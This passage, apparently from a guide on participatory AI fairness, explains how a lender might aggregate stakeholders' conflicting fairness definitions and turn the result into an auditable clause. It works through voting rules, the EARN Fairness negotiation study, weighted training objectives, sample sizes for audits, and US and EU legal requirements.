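Feffer and colleagues also consider using the weights of one person chosen at random. The minority then wins exactly 30% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie. But this method leaves an important decision to chance and ignores what everyone else said. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests less arbitrary rules on Moral Machine data. These rules keep voters' preferences separate and are designed to share out a series of decisions proportionally. A lender could use such rules when it updates its model, but hardly from one applicant to the next, because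 identical applicants might then get different results.

Another option is to choose a definition that groups with opposing views both support. Community Notes, a system for adding context to social media posts, selects notes that people on opposing sides rate as helpful. Suppose 70 applicants rate demographic parity at 5 out of 5 and 30 rate it at 1, while both groups rate equal opportunity at 3.5 on average. Demographic parity has the higher overall average, at 3.8, but a rule like the one Community Notes uses would favour equal opportunity.

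### Keeping the requirements separate

A developer doesn't need to combine two demands if one model can meet both. Meeting both is easiest when the demands concern different features. For instance, women might ask for demographic parity by gender, while foreign workers ask for equal opportunity by worker status. The impossibility theorems don't directly rule this out, because they concern several definitions applied to the same groups.

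When the groups are the same, allowing a tolerance can sometimes make it possible to satisfy both definitions. The lender with groups A and B satisfies equal opportunity but has a 21-point gap in approval rates. If it approved 25 of the 70 non-repayers in group B instead of 14, the gap would shrink to 10 points and equal opportunity would still hold. But 11 more people would take on debts they can't repay.

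Voting on each requirement separately is riskier. Suppose a third of respondents want demographic parity and equal opportunity, a third want equal opportunity and predictive parity, and a third want demographic parity and predictive parity. A model can satisfy any one of these pairs, but each definition has two-thirds support, so the developer adopts all three. Demographic parity and predictive parity together require the lender to approve the same number of repayers in both groups. Equal opportunity requires it to approve twice as many in group A as in group B, because group A has 60 repayers and group B has 30. The lender can meet all three requirements only by approving no repayers.

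### Negotiating a definition

People who talk to one another can notice such conflicts and work out compromises. In the EARN Fairness framework they do so in four steps, which give it its name:

1. Explain. Each participant spends an hour with a researcher and an interactive tool that illustrates eight definitions with charts and individual cases.
2. Ask. In the same session, the participant ranks three favourite definitions, sets tolerances and gives reasons.
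3. Review. Participants meet in teams for another hour and go over the definitions together.
4. Negotiate. Each team looks for a definition that all its members accept.

Luo and colleagues tried this with 18 people without AI training, aged 18 to 47, using a credit-rating model. Participants considered fairness by age, gender and foreign-worker status. Seven ranked conditional statistical parity first, six the simple version of counterfactual fairness, and five consistency. Equal opportunity and equalized odds had one supporter each, and demographic parity had none. (The total is 20 because two people tied two definitions for first place.) Thirteen preferred to compare subgroups, such as young women, and four whole groups, such as all women. Only two of the 18 set the same three tolerances for groups, subgroups and individuals.

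The researchers deliberately put people with similar preferences in different teams of six and did not take part in the negotiations. One member of the third team missed the session.

| Team | How it decided | What it agreed on | First choices it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used majority votes to shorten the list, then discussed a three-three split | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness if someone complains | Equal opportunity, consistency |
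| 2 | Presented everyone's reasons, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness and consistency | Equalized odds |
| 3 | Held a debate, which a few members dominated | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups | Consistency |

All three teams reached agreement by combining definitions. But according to the individual rankings, four of the 17 negotiators lost their first choice entirely, and all four people who had preferred to compare whole groups ended up comparing subgroups.

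Sixteen of the 18 participants had ranked at least one definition that depends on people's true outcomes, such as equal opportunity or equalized odds, among their top three. No team kept any of these definitions, because they were few people's first choice. As a result, no team's agreement includes a check on whether applicants who would repay get approved.

Luo and colleagues suggest a points system as one way to break a permanent deadlock, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity would win with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. This scoring would hide the same concern, because the four definitions based on true outcomes split at least 29 points among them. They describe such scoring as a technical answer to a problem that is only partly technical.

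The agreements also need testing before anyone uses them. A model that passes the counterfactual test may still approve young women less often than other applicants with similar jobs, and correcting this may make the model fail that test. A team's ranking of its definitions suggests which should prevail, but not how large a violation of the other is acceptable. There may also be too few data to check every subgroup. Three yes-or-no features create eight subgroups, and dividing each by three employment categories leaves an average of about eight people per cell in a test set of 200.

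All the participants were potential borrowers, so the study shows that people in a similar position can agree, but it doesn't show whether borrowers and lenders can. Discussion may still help when it doesn't produce agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes brings people's rankings closer to a common scale, which makes cycles less likely in a later vote.

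A developer could also use software to mediate between stakeholders. *Fair Agents* (2026) describes a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which using a language model as the mediator could favour marginalized groups, while voting methods tended to maximize overall benefit.

### Weighting several criteria in one model

A weighted formula can include several definitions at once. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, train a model to minimize

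average prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈).

Each R is a fairness score that compares a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one as a ratio, so 1 means equality. The eight scores come from three choices: whether to compare groups or matched individuals, whether to treat existing differences between groups as legitimate or as the result of injustice, and whether to count everyone or only people who truly qualify. Stakeholders set the weights w, and λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy.

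In the paper's case studies, the researchers chose one score for each imagined group of stakeholders after reading the literature, so no real stakeholders supplied the weights. The researchers leave studies with users to future work. In their example with COMPAS records, public safety advocates want similarly risky individuals to get similar predictions, while civil rights organizations want equal outcomes across groups.

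| Weights for public safety and civil rights | Public safety's score | Civil rights' score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety's choice alone | 0.83 | not reported | 94.3% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |
| Civil rights' choice alone | not reported | 0.95 | 96.1% |

Equal weights can leave one group with a larger loss than another. With weights of 0.5 each, public safety advocates score 0.13 lower than they could alone, and civil rights organizations score 0.03 lower. The losses are nearly equal, at 0.07 and 0.06, when public safety advocates have a weight of 0.9 and civil rights organizations have 0.1. The comparison is rough because public safety's own choice used a smaller λ, but the paper's healthcare example shows the same pattern. Stakeholders negotiating over weights should see the resulting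 scores, because a split that looks fair may mislead them.

A weighted total can also hide a failure. With equal weights, the two scores average 0.81, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though one is only 0.70. Setting a minimum for each score would prevent this.

The accuracy figures may be unreliable. Rahman and colleagues report about 97% accuracy on the COMPAS records before any adjustment for fairness, whereas the models that Jung and colleagues trained on such records were wrong about at least 32% of defendants. The inputs Rahman and colleagues used may have included information that reveals who reoffended. If so, the table is a poor guide to how much accuracy a real court would lose by making its predictions fairer.

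### Comparing the methods

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when at least three options can win, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences under any voting rule that doesn't involve chance or a dictator. The methods differ in how easy they are to manipulate and in what they offer a minority.

| Method | Protection for minorities | Openness to manipulation | Is the result a coherent definition? |
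|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None, if the majority votes together | None with two options, some with more | Yes, if people vote on whole definitions; separate votes can conflict |
| Borda count | Some, if others rank the minority's choice second | High | Yes, if people rank whole definitions |
| Averaged weights | Less than proportional in disputed cases | High, if people state their own weights | One formula, though perhaps nobody's view |
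| Median of each weight | None, if the majority agrees | Low for individuals, higher for groups | One formula, though perhaps nobody's view |
| One person at random | Proportional on average | None | Yes, that person's |
| Separate requirements | Strong | People can demand more than they need | Only if one model can meet them all |
| Unanimous negotiation | Strong in principle, weaker if a few people dominate | People can hold out for concessions | Often a combination that needs testing |

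A developer can use different methods for different parts of the definition. In the lender's case, a negotiation could produce a few candidate definitions, and the developer could discard any that no useful model can meet. Applicants could then compare the remaining definitions in pairwise votes, and the median of their preferred tolerances could set the tolerance. Before adopting the winning definition, the developer should check the answers of the people who like it least, because the votes don't measure how serious their complaints are.

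### When nobody agrees

Sometimes people will still disagree when the time runs out. The lender will then either keep its current model or adopt a new one, and both choices favour somebody. It should record enough for an outsider to see what the disagreement was and how the lender resolved it:

- how many people in each group preferred each definition and tolerance, including those whose view lost
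- the reasons they gave, and whether they disagreed about facts, such as why repayment rates differ, or about values
- which combinations of demands the developer tested, and which of them no model could meet
- who made the final choice, by what rule, and whether they had announced the rule beforehand
- which definition would have won under other reasonable rules
- what the losing side gave up, measured on the actual model
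- what new evidence would reopen the question, and when the lender will next ask

For the 100 applicants who ranked three definitions, the record would show that the lender adopted equal opportunity because it won both of its head-to-head votes, although only 25 people ranked it first. It would also show that plurality voting would have selected demographic parity and that the single transferable vote would have selected predictive parity. It would include the 21-point gap in approval rates, which the 40 people who ranked demographic parity first still object to.

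## Turning the answers into a requirement that can be audited

The lender with groups A and B has adopted equal opportunity, but an auditor could not yet test its model against that definition. The requirement that "applicants who would repay should have the same chance of approval in both groups" does not specify which applicants count, how to find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, or how large a difference between the groups is acceptable. Someone who decides these points after seeing the results could probably choose answers that make the model pass.

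Staff at the Dutch bank ING had trouble with this step. Sethia (2021), in *Multi-Level Fairness Framework*, reports nine interviews there about three machine learning models, with roles such as model owner, developer and domain expert. Sethia concluded that staff needed help considering fairness in the first place, specifying a definition, and finding terms that colleagues from different backgrounds could all understand. Sethia then designed a digital workflow in which staff specify the inequalities that matter, choose a definition, add fairness steps to the development process and consider trade-offs. Sethia tested a prototype in four interviews at the bank, which is too few to show whether the workflow produces better requirements. Borrowers had no part in the study because all the interviews took place inside the bank.

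### From an agreed view to a clause

The lender has seven decisions to make:

1. Population. Which applications does the clause cover? If it covers only completed ones, it misses people whom the website turned away on the first page.
2. Features. Which groups does it compare, and how does the lender know who belongs to them? US lenders generally may not ask about race or sex on ordinary consumer loans. Some estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds error to every later figure.
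3. Formula. This includes the outcome as well as the comparison. Equal opportunity depends on who would repay, which a lender never observes for the people it refuses.
4. Tolerance. How large a gap is acceptable, and is it a difference or a ratio?
5. Confidence level. How sure must the auditor be, and what happens if the data are inconclusive?
6. Test data. Who draws the sample, from which records, and how large is it?
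7. Review date. When does the clause expire, and what would reopen it sooner?

The following is an example of a complete clause. Its 5-point tolerance is invented, but it is close to the average values participants chose in the credit study by Luo and colleagues.

> This clause covers every application for a six-month loan of up to $2,000 that the lender decides in 2027, including those its website rejects automatically. It compares groups A and B, as applicants describe themselves on an optional form that neither the model nor the loan officers see. A repayer is an applicant who repays the loan within 90 days of its final due date. For a refused applicant, the same test applies to the first similar loan they take elsewhere within three months, according to a credit bureau. The model's approval rates for repayers in the two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points. An independent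 auditor tests this on a random sample of applications that the developer did not use for training, with at least 1,200 repayers from each group. The model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points, and fails if the interval lies entirely outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive, and the lender must gather more records and repeat the test within six months. The lender publishes the result and both groups' approval rates, and the head of consumer lending is responsible for compliance. The lender and a panel of applicants review the clause by 1 March 2029, or sooner if the lender replaces the model or either group's repayment rate changes by more than 5 points.

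The approval rates are there for the 40 applicants who ranked demographic parity first and lost.

The weakest part of the clause is its definition of a repayer. Applicants whom the bank wrongly refuses pay twice the interest elsewhere, so some will default on a loan that they would have repaid at the bank's price. Suppose the model approves 54 of the 60 people in group A who would repay the bank, but only 24 of the 30 in group B, a gap of 10 points. If three of the six people wrongly refused in B default on their costlier loans, and none in A do, the auditor counts only 27 repayers in B. The measured approval rates are then 90% in A and 89% in B, a gap of about 1 point.

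The lender could avoid this problem by lending to a random sample of applicants regardless of the model's prediction. To find 1,200 repayers in each group, it would need 2,000 applicants from A and 4,000 from B. The model would have refused about 3,120 of these applicants, and about 2,880 of those would fail to repay. Checking fairness this precisely would put thousands of people into debt. A much smaller trial could at least show whether the credit bureau's records are badly misleading.

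### Why a tolerance needs a sample size

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For the difference between two groups' approval rates, p₁ and p₂, the interval extends on either side of the observed difference by roughly

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. Suppose a test set contains 60 people from one group and 140 from the other, and the model approves about 70% of each. The margin is then 1.96 × √[0.21/60 + 0.21/140] = 0.139, or about ±14 points. Even if the two observed rates are identical, the true gap could plausibly be 14 points in either direction, so nobody can verify a 5-point tolerance with this test set.

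| People in each group | Margin at 70% approval | Largest observed gap that passes a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±12.7 points | None |
| 500 | ±5.7 points | None |
| 1,000 | ±4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 2,600 | ±2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.3 points | 3.7 points |

With fewer than about 650 people in each group, no model can pass the audit. With 2,600 in each group, a model with no real gap passes about 95% of the time, while one with a real gap of 2.5 points passes about half the time, although it meets the requirement. A lender that wants to pass reliably has to aim for a gap well below the tolerance or collect more data.

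The lender's clause needs fewer people because approval rates among repayers are near 90%, and rates vary less from sample to sample when they are close to 0% or 100%. With 1,200 repayers in each group, the margin is ±2.4 points. The original example has only 60 repayers in A and 30 in B, so the margin is ±13 points. The observed gap of zero is therefore weak evidence that the lender treats repayers in the two groups alike.

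Participants who choose a tolerance should see how many people an auditor would need to sample to verify it. One person in the credit study set a tolerance of 0.5% for every feature. An auditor would need about 258,000 people in each group to verify that tolerance for approval rates near 70%, with a margin of error of half the tolerance.

The clause also has to specify who bears the burden of proof when the data are uncertain. Here the lender must show that the gap is small. If the auditor instead had to show that the gap was too large, a lender with 60 and 140 test cases would pass unless the observed gap exceeded 19 points, and lenders would benefit from keeping few records. Hu and colleagues likewise required evidence that the model met the requirement when they tested ResNet50.

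Some robustness clauses are easier to check because they require no repayment records and no second group. The lender could promise that raising or lowering an applicant's stated income by 1% would reverse the decision for fewer than one applicant in 100. The auditor picks 299 applications at random, makes both changes to each and runs the model again. If no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the promise holds, because if the changes reversed decisions for 1% of applicants, the chance of finding no reversals among 299 would be less than 5%.

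### Using public input to rule out modelling choices

Developers make many other choices that affect the result of a fairness test. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about eight of these choices, using the example of a model that predicts whether US residents with low incomes have public health insurance.

Four choices concerned the model: which racial groups' records to include in the training data, whether to leave out race or sex as features, how to divide incomes into bands, and whether to use a simple or a complex model. These allow 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 different models. The other four choices concerned evaluation: which fairness measure to use, whether to compare all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else, which part of the population to test on, and whether to exclude from the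 test any groups missing from the training data. These allow 48 evaluations of each model.

The participants were 517 unpaid volunteers from around the world, most of whom came through a music-themed citizen science website. They read a short explanation of each choice and could skip the choice or suggest an alternative. For each description, fewer than 10% said they did not understand it, but the researchers did not test their understanding.

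About half of the participants chose to include all racial groups, out of 511 possible combinations. The second most popular choice was to use only white people's records, and Simson and colleagues suspect that their introductory text may have contributed to this. Public input narrowed several choices but not the choice of fairness definition, because participants split almost evenly between equal sensitivity (equal opportunity) and equal precision (predictive parity).

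For evaluation, the most popular options were to compare all the groups, test on the whole population and leave nobody out. Researchers are often less careful. Of 59 reviewed studies that used the COMPAS records, 53 had reduced race to two groups.

Simson and colleagues then built all 16,352 models and evaluated each in all 48 ways. The largest gap between groups ranged from 0 to 1, the full possible range, and much of the extreme variation came from the evaluation rather than the model. A developer could therefore leave an unfair model unchanged and report whichever evaluation makes it look fair, which is called fairness hacking. To prevent this, the lender should give its clause to the auditor before anyone computes a result. Fixing the participants' most popular evaluation choices would leave two of the 48 evaluations, which differ only in the fairness measure.

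The participants' favourite model also came close to the best available trade-off between predictive performance and fairness. However, Simson and colleagues warn that majority votes can reinforce existing imbalances of power. They suggest letting the public rule options out and developers choose from the rest. For example, if the public rejected models that exclude any racial group from training, 32 of the 16,352 models would be left. This limited role is appropriate because the participants were a convenience sample judging a hypothetical system.

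Comparing every group makes the sample-size problem worse. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders made up 0.4% of the data, so a random sample would need about 650,000 people to include 2,600 of them. Nine groups also form 36 pairs, and the largest of 36 gaps will often look big by chance. A clause that covers small groups should require oversampling them and adjusting for the number of comparisons.

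### What laws and standards already fix

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to prescribing a formula. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. This is done for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, and the employer publishes the ratios. The law sets no pass mark, and its rules don't require a confidence interval. If an employer selects 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.11.

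The four-fifths rule does supply a benchmark, a ratio of 80%. It comes from the 1978 federal guidelines, which allow for chance in small samples. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, plans to withdraw the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though no final rule had appeared. The EEOC expects other agencies to keep using the guidelines. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's benchmark, but liability for disparate impact would remain because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

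Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, such as a rule against lending to people who moved recently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to state that the Act does not cover such harm, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Courts may disagree with the bureau (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026), but it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement even before the rule took effect (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). A US lender can still adopt a clause about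 unequal results, but it has less legal pressure to do so.

The EU's AI Act regulates credit scoring as a high-risk use but does not set a formula for fairness or robustness. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and says providers must declare their accuracy metrics, but it does not specify a perturbation set or a tolerance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect these legal terms with machine learning research, partly to help the people drafting technical standards.

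Those standards are late, which is partly why the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

From December 2027, lenders that use high-risk credit scoring will also have to assess its impact on fundamental rights before first use. *Article 27* of the Act requires them to list the groups the system may affect, the specific risks to each, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. It does not require them to consult anyone in those groups, though the European Commission's *Recital 96* page includes the suggestion that they "could involve" representatives of affected people. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, notes that critics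 have faulted the final text for not requiring consultation. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, ENNHRI (2025), considers stakeholder engagement essential to such an assessment.

The 2026 amendments also affect how an auditor can work. A new Article 4a lets developers and lenders process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias when other data aren't sufficient. But no other party may access the data, and the lender must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor may therefore have to send its test to the lender and receive only the counts, and the next audit may need new data.

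Guidance from standards bodies mostly concerns process. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends evaluating fairness and consulting affected communities where necessary, but it does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), a technical report on bias from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes several fairness measures without choosing one. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI within an organization, requires the organization to identify interested parties' requirements and decide which to address.

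| Law or guidance | What it fixes | What stakeholders could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | The impact ratio and the groups | A tolerance, a confidence level, additional definitions |
| US four-fifths rule | A ratio and an 80% benchmark | A stricter tolerance, additional definitions |
| US Regulation B | A ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected feature | The formula and tolerance, within that ban |
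| EU AI Act | Duties to test, document and assess | The formula, perturbation set and tolerance, subject to discrimination law |
| NIST and ISO guidance | Steps for managing risk | Almost everything |

### When the lender cannot do what people asked

Participants should learn whether the criterion they want is mathematically impossible to meet or only expensive. Suppose the applicants' panel wants equal opportunity and an approval gap of at most 5 points, down from the present 21. The lender could achieve both by approving 30 of the 70 non-repayers in group B, up from 14. With the current model, each point by which the gap narrows this way adds one unpaid loan per 100 applicants in B. If the lender decides that 16 more is too many, it shouldn't substitute a tolerance of 15 points without telling the panel. It should show the panel the costs of several tolerances and ask again, and it should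 also ask the people who would take on the debts.

If a group is too small to test, the lender can combine several years of records or have people review individual refusals. In the meantime, it should report the requirement as unverified.

When a criterion seems unlawful, the problem may be the method of meeting it rather than the aim. If A and B are racial groups, a US lender that equalized approval rates among applicants who would repay by setting a lower cut-off for B would be treating applicants differently by race. It could instead look for another model that applies one rule to everyone. Such a search may well succeed, because Simson and colleagues found many models with nearly equal performance but very different gaps between groups. The lender should still get legal advice before choosing a model for its effect on racial groups.

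The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also gives lenders the option of special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the 2026 rule practically eliminates these programmes for for-profit lenders. If the aim itself is unlawful, the lender has to drop it and tell participants why.

The AI Act makes the developer of a high-risk system responsible for its robustness. The lender is responsible for the rights assessment and must submit it to a national authority. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through that authority. But because consultation is optional, no one has to answer to the participants under these provisions if the lender ignores their criterion.

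The lender therefore has to create that responsibility itself. The example clause assigns it to the head of consumer lending, who, unlike most developers, can stop the model. If this person departs from the agreed criterion, they should publish what the participants chose, what the lender is doing instead, why, and the estimated effect on each group. They should also give the panel a chance to object. If the lender buys its model, the purchase contract should require the seller to give the auditor access. If nobody publishes a reason within 30 days, the clause can require loan officers to make the decisions until somebody does.
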